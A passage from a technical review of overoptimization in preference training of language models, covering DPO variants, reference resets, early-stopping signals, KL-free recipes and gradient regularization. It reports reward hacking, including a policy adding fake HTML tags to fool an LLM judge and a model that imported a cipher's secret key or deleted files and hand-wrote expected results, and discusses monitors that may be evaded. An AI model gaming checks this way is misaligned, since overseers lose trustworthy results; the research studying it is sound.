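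Economists who model choices have long allowed people to differ in how sharply they distinguish between options. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, apply this idea to β. In the DPO loss, a large β means that a given difference between responses produces a nearly certain choice, and a small β means a less consistent one. They replace the single value with a distribution and minimize

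−log E[σ(βu)],

where E averages over β. Training learns the distribution together with the policy. Every pair shares the same distribution, so the method doesn't need to decide which pairs are ambiguous.

Averaging over β still changes how much each pair counts. Suppose β is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability instead of fixed at 0.1. If the policy ranks a pair against its label by 30 nats, the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.095 to 0.015. This protects the policy from odd labels by, in effect, treating them as weak preferences. At a margin of +60 nats, the weight is about eight times as large as with the fixed coefficient, so training keeps pushing the policy on pairs it has already learned.

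Imai and colleagues compared a log-normal and a gamma distribution with DPO at β = 0.1. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and measured how often it beat its supervised starting point. On PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 annotators and many value-laden questions, the win rate was 51.1% with DPO, 59.6% with the log-normal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. On HH, it was 69.3% with DPO, 71.7% with the log-normal version and 58.2% with the gamma version. Training took about 2% longer than DPO with the log-normal distribution and 10% longer with the gamma.

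The learned spread of β shrank quickly on HH and stayed wider on the more varied datasets, as expected if it reflects real differences between people. The model represents differences only in how strongly people prefer a response, and assumes that they agree on which response is better. The reported results are final win rates and preference margins, which do not show whether the larger weight on clear pairs leads to earlier overoptimization.

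### Moving the reference

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) designed TR-DPO to reduce overoptimization in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They explain that a pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so if the chosen responses have by then begun to lose probability to responses outside the data, little in the loss reverses the trend. Moving the reference to the current policy resets every margin to zero and every gradient weight to half of β.

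Some DPO variants update the reference policy during training, in one of two ways familiar from reinforcement learning. Gradual mixing moves the reference a fraction φ of the way toward the current policy at each step, making it a moving average. Periodic copying resets the reference to the current policy at intervals.

When φ is 0.6, a common setting in the experiments, the reference lags a steadily moving policy by less than two steps. Margins then stay close to zero and the loss barely restrains the policy, so how far the policy moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of training.

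As in reinforcement learning, training to convergence k times and copying the policy into the reference between rounds gives the same margin as one round with a coefficient of β/k. Any lasting advantage of copying must therefore come from the path that training takes.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH with DPO and TR-DPO, using a range of coefficients. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. The two methods scored alike at low KL, but DPO's ratings began to fall at a lower KL than TR-DPO's, which reached a higher peak. Lowering β with a fixed reference moved DPO to higher KL but did not reproduce that peak. This is direct evidence that TR-DPO has a higher frontier, although it comes from one model size and a small, unusual set of prompts.

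"Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment" also compares TR-DPO and DPO runs that ended at the same KL, with β = 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO. TR-DPO had higher ratings and gave more probability to both the chosen and the rejected responses, which suggests that less probability had shifted to responses outside the data. Updating the reference also reduced this shift, on average over 100 seeds, in the small tree of paths that Rafailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate it.

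Direct comparisons gave less uniform results. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with DPO on 500 prompts per setting. TR-DPO used φ = 0.6 for mixing and an interval of 512 steps for copying. The table gives the percentages of prompts on which TR-DPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Pythia model | HH, mixing | HH, copying | Reddit, mixing | Reddit, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 42.4 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 36.8 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
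| 6.9B | 35.0 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 37.4 | 40.0 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| 12B | 40.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 34.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve settings. The difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of these results are close to a tie. At the reported batch size of 128, one pass over the Reddit data takes about 573 steps, so resetting the reference every 512 steps would allow only one reset, near the end of training. This makes the 6.9-billion-parameter model's 8.4-point lead hard to attribute to the resets.

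The method is also sensitive to its settings. On HH, TR-DPO lost 51.0% of comparisons and won 29.6% when copying every 64 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, however, an interval of 32 worked well. Starting from a supervised version of that model, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and TR-DPO reached about 27.5% with either update. TR-DPO added 3% to 4% to training time. The reference's log-probabilities also can't be computed in advance, so the reference has to stay in memory.

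Most of the adaptive methods have results for the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The table combines numbers from the papers that introduced these methods.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | – |
| TR-DPO, mixing | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, copying | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
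| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

TR-DPO gained about nine points in raw win rate but only about three after length adjustment, so much of its lead on this benchmark probably comes from longer answers. ε-DPO scores best on the two measures in the table that length affects less, though Arena-Hard does not correct for length in the same way.

### Later tests of TR-DPO

The effects were much smaller in more recent comparisons. In the 2026 study by Ackermann and colleagues that tested reference resets in reinforcement learning, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 45.5% with TR-DPO and 45.9% with DPO. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to DPO, compared a fixed reference with one that moves 0.5% of the way toward the policy at each step. With 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the moving reference scored 62.8% on a set of mathematics problems and 45.1% on open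 question answering, compared with 62.4% and 44.7% for the fixed reference. The moving reference also slightly improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

These comparisons use final scores, so they do not directly contradict the curves of Gorbatovski and colleagues, where the methods differed only at high KL. A moving reference helps little if training stops before DPO's quality starts to fall.

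The frontier test by Lee and colleagues is a more serious challenge to TR-DPO. On the same HH dataset, both versions of TR-DPO used more KL than DPO and ε-DPO, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at equal KL. The two teams used different models, judges and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO only with constant values of β, and they suggest exploring a schedule for β. In reinforcement learning, such a schedule recovered part of the benefit of resets. Testing one in DPO would show how much of TR-DPO's higher peak depends on moving the reference.

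## Early stopping and its warning signs

Early stopping limits how long the policy is optimized without changing the training objective. The trainer monitors some quantity during the run and, when that quantity meets a trigger condition, ends training or returns to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). At least in the sweep by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty affects gold reward much as early stopping does, so stopping should reach about the same best quality as a penalty if the developer can recognize when gold reward peaks.

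The stopping point doesn't have to be exact. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so √KL grows in proportion to the steps. On the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, a run c times as long as the ideal one then achieves a fraction c(1 − log c) of the maximum gain. Stopping 25% too early or too late loses about 3% of that gain. Stopping at half the ideal length loses 15%, and training for twice the ideal length loses 39%.

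Stopping late does not have to reduce the final model's quality. If the trainer has saved checkpoints, the developer can return to the best one and lose only the compute used after it, as long as some measurement shows which one was best.

### Stopping by angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs no gold evaluations during training. The paper studies finite decision processes, which are tasks with a limited number of situations and actions. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, or how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Average reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to the direction of change in the frequencies that raises reward fastest. The directions for the proxy and the true reward are separated by an angle.

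The frequencies a policy can achieve form a convex region with flat sides. Training roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, which goes straight in the proxy reward's direction until it hits a side, then slides along that side. Each new side turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy reward rises less per unit of distance. The true reward falls once the path points more than 90° away from the true reward's direction.

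In two dimensions, suppose the proxy reward points due east and rises by 1 per unit of distance in that direction. The true reward rises at the same rate in its own direction, which the developer knows only to be within 30° of east. The policy can move 2 units east before it hits a side that runs 40° north of east. After one more unit, it hits another side that runs 75° north of east.

| Stretch of the path | Proxy gain | True gain, if the true reward points 30° south of east | True gain, if it points 30° north of east |
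|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units due east | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 unit at 40° | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 1 unit at 75° | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.71 |

Each reward's gain is the distance moved times the cosine of the angle between the path and that reward's direction. On the last stretch, the proxy still rises, but the southern candidate falls because its direction is 105° from the path.

Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and true rewards. A stretch of the path at an angle φ from the proxy is guaranteed to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently, cos φ > sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. For θ = 30°, the limit is half the maximum rate, so the run ends before the last stretch, where the rate is 0.26 of the maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate keeps shrinking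 along the path, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on it.

The guarantee can make a run stop too early. If the true reward points north, the run stops at 2.72 when it could have reached 3.42, a loss of 21%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grid worlds, random decision processes with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped tasks. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With it, the true reward never fell. But stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task, with smaller losses when the angle was small. In about four out of five cases there was no fall to prevent, so the rule gives up a lot of reward for protection that is usually unnecessary. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

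Applying the rule to a language model would require an upper bound on the angle and estimates of the model's occupancy measure, which are noisy and take a lot of computation. Setting the bound too high only stops the run too soon, but setting it too low can make the result as bad as with no rule. Expert judgments could supply the bound, but they are themselves gold labels.

The rule is nearly useless when the angle between the proxy and gold rewards is large. In the earlier example with three responses, each policy can be treated as a point given by its three probabilities. After subtracting their averages, the proxy rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the gold rewards are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. As directions in this space, they are 90° apart. The rule would stop a policy that follows the penalized optima as soon as it left the reference, even though continuing would have raised its gold reward from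 0.25 to 0.40.

The same assumption about the angle also yields a penalty, because the worst-case true reward is proportional to the policy's component along the proxy minus tan θ times its component perpendicular to the proxy. Maximizing this expression searches over all policies, whereas a stopping rule can choose only among those that training passes through.

### Watching gold reward

The most direct signal to stop training is a fall in gold reward, which people or a trusted judge measure on fresh responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues measured the rise and fall of plain PPO at only two checkpoints, steps 79 and 158, so their results show that the peak had passed but not where it was.

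Measuring more often quickly becomes expensive. If labelers compare each checkpoint's responses with a fixed baseline, detecting a five-point fall in the win rate between two checkpoints at two standard errors takes about 800 comparisons per checkpoint.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. They designed the rule for cloud platforms, where ending a failing run frees processors for other customers. They tested it in a simulator in which 60% of the RLHF runs overoptimize, peaking between 55% and 75% of the way through, and the others keep improving. Evaluations occur every 15% of the run.

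| Stopping rule | Overoptimizing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Training loss is a poor signal because it levels off at a similar point in both kinds of run. The evaluation score separates them well, but its second fall comes after the peak by at least 15% of the run's length. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% at the standard interval and less than 1% when evaluating every 30%. A rule requiring four consecutive falls almost never stopped a run, because few evaluations remain after the peak.

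The rule becomes gradually less accurate as noise increases. When the standard deviation of the noise was 0.05, the rule stopped 89% of overoptimizing runs and 7% of healthy ones. At 0.12, it stopped 70% and 14%.

The task is easier on the simulated curves than it would be in practice, because healthy simulated runs improve until the end, whereas real ones often level off. On a flat curve with independent noise, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice, and six evaluations have about a 52% chance of triggering the rule at least once. A false alarm on a plateau does little harm unless the run would have started improving again. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay on real training records.

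### A threshold on KL

Stopping at a chosen KL requires no labels during the run, and the trainer often computes KL anyway. But KL doesn't measure quality, so the threshold has to be based on earlier runs that located where quality peaked. Gao and colleagues found peaks at similar KL for two policy sizes, which supports reusing a threshold within one training method. It doesn't support reusing one across methods, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while small, targeted changes can alter behavior a great deal.

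A KL threshold can also miss overoptimization altogether. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can exploit a feature such as a flattering tone with little increase in KL. If the reference flatters the user in 10% of its answers and the policy does so in all of them, with no other change, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is too low to trigger a threshold of 6 nats.

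Stopping too early, the opposite error, can happen when KL rises and then falls within a run. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In ordinary RLHF, where the reward is given at the end of the response, the policy moved too far from the reference and then back toward it as training converged, tracing a hook on a plot of reward against KL.

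Suppose a run's KL climbs to 12 nats and then settles at 6. A threshold of 8 nats would stop the run during the climb, even though the final policy would have had a lower KL and possibly a higher reward. A single KL value doesn't indicate whether the policy is moving away from the reference model or back toward it.

These runs used a target-KL controller, which can cause overshoot. But with batches of 16 and the training library's usual horizon of 10,000, the controller could change β by at most 0.03% per update, so it probably contributed little. More likely, training first changes the policy in many ways that raise KL, and the penalty later reverses the changes that earn little reward. That would fit the unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues, in which KL only rose. A KL threshold may therefore be more reliable without a penalty.

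Chan and colleagues had early stopping turned off, so they inferred the risk of a premature stop from the shape of the path rather than observing one. Their method, which spreads the final score over the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention to each one, gave a smoother path with more reward at almost every KL. In other set-ups, a developer could wait until KL has stayed above the threshold for several evaluations, though this would delay the alarm.

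### Signals from a second reward model

A held-out reward model, whose score training does not maximize, is a cheap substitute for fresh labels. It helps only if its errors differ from the proxy's. The one Mukobi and colleagues used might have given no warning of overoptimization, because its scores tended to agree with the proxy's.

The second model's internal representation may be more informative than its score. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers (at most 128 in their experiments). The model is trained to keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. Most of the responses that GPT-4 judged overoptimized, because they were overcautious, off-target or repetitive, lay far from the supervised model's responses in this compressed space.

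The cluster separation index turns this into a single number:

1. Group the policy's responses into clusters in the compressed space.
2. Measure the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response from the supervised model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 200. If 100 of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 780.

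In a run that used an ordinary reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues found that such jumps coincided with the appearance of outliers on all 16 datasets they examined. The index is built to measure something close to the appearance of outliers, and the link to quality rests on GPT-4's labels. They do not report how many steps separated the jump from the peak in quality, or how often the index jumped in healthy runs. They acknowledge that the signal has some latency and requires generating responses to test prompts.

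Their stopping rule fires when the index changes by more than ten times its average past change. This catches a sudden break but can miss steady drift. If the index rose by the same amount at every evaluation, each change would equal the past average and the rule would never fire. Even if each change were twice the one before, the rule would not fire until the eleventh change.

The later *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* replaces the clusters with a statistical test. The test measures how far a response lies from the supervised model's responses, using the same distance that the paper uses as a penalty. If the supervised model's responses are normally distributed, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, so the test can flag any response farther out than 99% of them should be. With 128 dimensions, the average squared distance is 128 and the cutoff is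 about 168. The warning sign is the share of flagged responses, which should be about 1% for the supervised model.

With four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In the same experiments, the win rate of policies trained with an ordinary reward model fell in the later stages. Neither this test nor the cluster index works in the representation of an ordinary reward model, where outliers often have nothing wrong with them. A developer can still use the ordinary model for the reward but has to train a bottleneck model for monitoring.

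A warning signal also becomes less useful once training optimizes it. Runs that penalize the distance have few flagged responses, partly as a direct effect of the penalty. A low share of flagged responses is therefore weaker evidence of quality in these runs than in a run without the penalty.

### Detecting known exploits

Recent work on the onset of reward hacking often uses programming tasks, where researchers can build in a loophole and detect when a model uses it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the loophole. They recorded 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. A policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times.

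Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks how likely each prompt is to get a correct, hacking or other response. It learns from a few real runs how each batch of outcomes shifts these probabilities, including those for other prompts. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each target recipe were off by 23.5%. So a fixed number of steps, chosen from a few earlier runs, is an unreliable stopping point even when the recipe stays the same.

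The forecasts can also be used to delay onset. Simulating different orders for the same training problems identified one that delayed it by 96.6%. But by the time half of all responses are exploits, training has gone on far too long, so a stopping rule would need a lower threshold. The method also requires a detector for the exploit, which is rarely available for the unknown errors of a learned reward model.

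Monitors that read a model's internal representations also need examples of hacking. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), two such monitors flagged nearly all of 278 hacking responses, with few false alarms among 275 ordinary ones. They still did so after being used to shape the reward during training, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to hack in ways the monitor doesn't detect. But the test used the same responses before and after training, so it could not show whether the trained models had found new exploits that the monitors miss. The gradient norm, another internal signal, does not need labeled examples of exploits.

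### What stopping and penalties cost

If a penalty and a well-timed stop reach the same gold reward, the choice between them depends on compute, tuning and labels.

| | KL penalty | Early stopping on gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | One for each coefficient tried | One, continued past the peak |
| Extra work during a run | Reference probabilities for every response | Evaluation of each checkpoint |
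| Gold labels | One evaluation for each coefficient | One evaluation for each checkpoint |
| Reuse in a similar project | Coefficient may carry over | Best step may change from run to run |

With 800 comparisons per evaluation, testing five coefficients takes 4,000 comparisons and five training runs, while evaluating ten checkpoints takes 8,000 comparisons but only one run. Early stopping therefore saves compute but uses more labels, which suits large models when the judge is cheap. Stopping at a preset KL or proxy reward needs few labels during the run, but setting that threshold first requires gold evaluations.

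Tuning a penalty can involve the learning rate as well as β. Miao and colleagues compared their bottleneck policy with policies trained on an ordinary reward model under various penalties. On prompts asking for help, the bottleneck policy won 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5% against the best setting, a β of 0.001. It won 62.0% and lost 11.2% against a β of 0.1. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth while keeping β at 0.001 weakened the penalized policy about as much, and the bottleneck policy won 64.1% and lost 11.8%. Searching over both settings multiplies the number of runs, and early stopping removes only β from that search, so the learning rate still needs tuning.

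Choosing the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.7 points better than it is. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint again corrects the estimate but requires another 800 comparisons.

Stopping also can't produce a policy that the run never reached. If training collapses into nearly identical answers before quality has risen much, no checkpoint gives answers that are both good and varied, while a penalty could have prevented the collapse. A small penalty can also make the exact stopping point matter less, because KL then levels off and a slow evaluation does less damage.

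## Training without a KL penalty

With β at zero, training doesn't need a reference model, which saves memory and a forward pass for every response. Gao and colleagues found the same gold reward at equal KL with and without a penalty, so removing it need not lower the best gold reward. But KL doesn't level off by itself without the penalty, so the outcome depends more on how accurate the reward is and when training stops.

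### Recipes that leave it out

*GLM-5* (2026), the developers' report on the language model of that name, says they removed the KL penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Because later training stages can erode skills learned in earlier ones, they use the last checkpoints of the earlier stages as teachers in a final stage. The policy generates responses, and the advantage of each token is log π_teacher − log π, with no other reward. On average, this update lowers KL(π ‖ π_teacher), which moves the policy back toward its earlier versions.

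Accounts of Moonshot's Kimi models conflict. According to Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues instead list K2, which Moonshot trained in real and synthetic environments according to *Kimi K2* (2025), among the models that keep a penalty. The form of the objective may explain the disagreement. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyze, the Kimi method fits β · log(π/πₜ) to the reward minus a baseline b, where πₜ is the policy that generated the responses. With squared error, each update is proportional to

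(r − b − β · log(π/πₜ)) · ∇log π.

Each response's reward is reduced by β times its log-ratio, as with an ordinary KL penalty in the reward. But πₜ changes every round, so the term doesn't hold the policy near a fixed starting point. One could reasonably call this either a KL penalty or training without a reference model. Lambert is the source for the claim that *Kimi K3* (2026), a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, has no penalty.

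Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained Qwen models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with programs checking the results. Their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. They give no figures for this comparison. Any penalty tends to lower the training reward, but a reward based on program checks should be closer to true quality than a reward model's score.

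Ivison and colleagues also evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one with the highest score on a terminal benchmark. This early stopping protected the final model from a later collapse.

GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also omit the penalty, according to Ackermann and colleagues. Lambert shows a run with β set to zero in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model generated about a million responses. Its reward climbed while its KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers healthy. Other recipes keep β at a small constant value, such as 0.05 in Open-instruct or 0.001 in DeepSeek-AI's recipe, which also used resets.

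### Drift from the sampler

The sampler is the copy of the policy that generated the training responses. If a long run generates fresh responses for every update, the policy can end up far from the reference but identical to the sampler. A policy can also differ from the sampler while still close to the reference. Lambert argues that, for models that use tools over many turns, drift from the sampler now causes more failures than drift from the reference.

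This drift has two main sources. Many trainers generate responses while updates continue, so the responses come from an older policy, up to four steps old in the set-up of Ivison and colleagues. Also, one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters.

Small differences add up over long responses. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by independent random errors of about 0.01 per token. Over 500 tokens, the total difference is typically about 0.22, which changes the response's probability by a factor of 1.25. Over 65,536 tokens, the maximum length in *Tmax*, it is typically about 2.56, a factor of 13. Consistent with this, Ivison and colleagues found that instability increased after ten turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

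Some recipes therefore mask a token, or exclude it from the update, when its probabilities in the training and generating programs differ too much. IcePop, the method in *GLM-5*, keeps a token only if the ratio of its training probability to its generating probability is between 1/2 and 2. Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), the method in *Tmax*, instead applies a threshold of 0.1 to the difference between the two probabilities.

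| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference | Ratio rule (1/2 to 2) | Difference rule (up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.0004 | Masks | Keeps |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.15 | Keeps | Masks |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.50 | Masks | Masks |

The ratio rule is highly sensitive to changes in rare tokens, even when those changes hardly affect what the model writes. The difference rule filters out those changes but detects moderate shifts in common tokens. In early experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPPO limited collapse better than GRPO, and sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 also helped.

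*GLM-5* combines its mask with PPO-style clipping. Its reasoning training uses fresh responses for each update, so the ratio that PPO clips should stay near 1, and most of the restriction on updates should come from the mask.

Like clipping, these masks limit each update but not the total distance from the starting model. A KL penalty toward the reference limits that total distance instead. It can limit the damage from bad updates without removing their cause, and it penalizes useful changes too. That would explain why a small penalty in *Tmax* made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward.

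### Why unpenalized runs can stay close

Training on the policy's own responses also tends to keep it near the starting model. Lambert cites *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which finds that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favors those with a small KL divergence from the original model.

The case of a reward that is 1 for correct responses and 0 for all others shows why this is plausible. Let p be the reference's probability of a correct response, and let π₀* be the reference restricted to its correct responses and rescaled. For any policy that is always correct,

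KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(1/p) + KL(π ‖ π₀*).

The smallest possible divergence is therefore log(1/p). A policy reaches it by dropping the incorrect responses and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. If p is 0.25, this divergence is 1.39 nats. A policy that always gives the same correct response, with a reference probability of 0.01, has the same reward but a divergence of 4.61 nats.

Supervised training on someone else's answers can lead to the second kind of policy, because the data determine which correct answers the model learns. Reinforcement learning reinforces the correct answers the model already gives, so it tends to end closer to π₀*. It usually won't reach π₀* exactly, because basic policy-gradient updates favor the more common of two correct answers.

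*RL's Razor* found that how much earlier skill a model lost was closely related to its KL from the original model on the new task, with an R² of 0.96. The paper attributed reinforcement learning's advantage entirely to its use of the policy's own responses. Lambert also cites a navigation experiment in which the rules changed after training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3%.

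These results concern forgetting rather than flawed rewards. Among policies with similar rewards, on-policy training finds one near the starting policy, but it still moves further away if an exploit earns more. Çağatan and Akgün's runs with a learned reward model were also on-policy, yet they quickly overoptimized when an entropy bonus replaced the KL penalty.

### Checkable and learned rewards

Lambert considers rewards much less prone to overoptimization when they come from a program that checks answers than when they are learned. One reason is that a correct-or-incorrect reward can't increase once the answer is correct. GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt, so when all of them are correct, their advantages are zero and the prompt no longer changes the policy. Ivison and colleagues remove these groups from the batch.

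A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within the group, so two responses with scores of 4.01 and 4.02 get the same advantages as two with scores of 0 and 1. Training can therefore keep optimizing for tiny score differences, which may be mostly error, long after the real differences in quality are gone.

Correcting the learned reward is another way to train without a penalty, but a poor correction can give worse results than none. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that maximizing the worst-case reward instead of limiting regret reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO on the uncorrected reward.

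A checking program can also be a flawed proxy. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review their 14,601 original terminal tasks. It classified 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce the correct solution and another 10.9% as leaking the answer. They later repaired or removed these tasks, but the version of their 9-billion-parameter model trained before the repairs still improved on tests with different checks, rising from 44.0% to 53.5% on a benchmark of real software bugs and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. Weak checks therefore do limited harm if solving the task is easier for the policy than finding the loophole.

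That can change as models become more capable or tasks become harder. The researchers lightly checked the final model's benchmark runs and found two clear attempts to cheat, both of which scored zero. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but imported its secret key. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, then created placeholders and wrote the expected results by hand.

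### A language model as the judge

Checkable rewards are harder to distinguish from learned ones when a language model does the checking, as it does for some of the reasoning tasks in *GLM-5*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the two kinds of checking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one set of runs, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, given the correct answer and the policy's reasoning, scored the response from 1 to 5. In both sets, formatting was worth up to 3 points and correctness up to 2. The table gives accuracy on test problems, with standard deviations over three seeds for the smaller policy.

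| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty did not help at either size and lowered the smaller policy's score by about 8 points. With the judge, the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) lost almost all of its initial ability without the penalty but improved by 18 points with it. The smaller policy scored 3.5 points higher with the penalty, but that difference is within the spread between seeds.

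In the smaller policy's unregularized run, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which caused the judge to misgrade answers even though it was given the correct one. Stopping early would have kept some of the accuracy.

The comparison probably understates what a KL penalty can do. Ackermann and colleagues fixed β at 0.05, a value carried over from their preference experiments, and a smaller value might have reduced accuracy less with the rule. They did not tune the strength of gradient regularization here either, though they tried two learning rates for it. They also report no spread across seeds for the collapse to 1.9%. Still, the large contrast between the rule and the judge suggests that developers should decide whether to drop the penalty based on how easily the policy can fool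 the checker rather than on whether the task has a correct answer.

A stronger judge is another remedy. An unregularized policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one trained with gradient regularization and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, in about the same time.

### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the reward's slope with respect to the model's parameters instead of the distance from a reference. Ackermann and colleagues would ideally maximize reward while keeping the proxy's error on the current responses small. Measuring that error requires fresh labels, so they use the gradient norm as a substitute. Each update has four steps:

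1. Generate responses, score them, and compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss.
2. Move the parameters a small distance, ε · g₁, in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same responses and scores.
4. Restore the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference (g₂ − g₁)/ε approximates the gradient of half the squared gradient norm. The update therefore lowers the loss plus γ/2 times the squared norm, where γ sets the regularization strength. In the GSM8K runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂, the gradient computed at a slightly worsened copy of the policy.

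At the exact top of any reward peak, flat or sharp, the gradient and the penalty are both zero. The method can favor flat peaks only because the parameters are never exactly at the top during training. If random updates keep moving the parameters equally far around two peaks, the peak with ten times the curvature has ten times the gradient on average and a hundred times the penalty.

The expected benefit for gold reward depends on exploits often being sharp peaks, which the experiments on reference resets also support. The most direct evidence comes from Reddit summarization, where a gold model labeled 4,096 pairs of the policy's responses. With strong gradient regularization, the proxy's error fell below its starting value, apparently because the policy had moved to responses that the proxy scored more accurately than the starting model's. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this drop with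 a KL penalty or with resets.

Gradient regularization also beat a tuned KL penalty on AlpacaFarm at all three model sizes, but it may not always be the better choice. In small ablations on Reddit summarization with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its best score was 58.4%. If this is the same kind of win rate as in the comparison between resets and a fixed reference, gradient regularization did worse than both on this task, though each ablation used only one seed.

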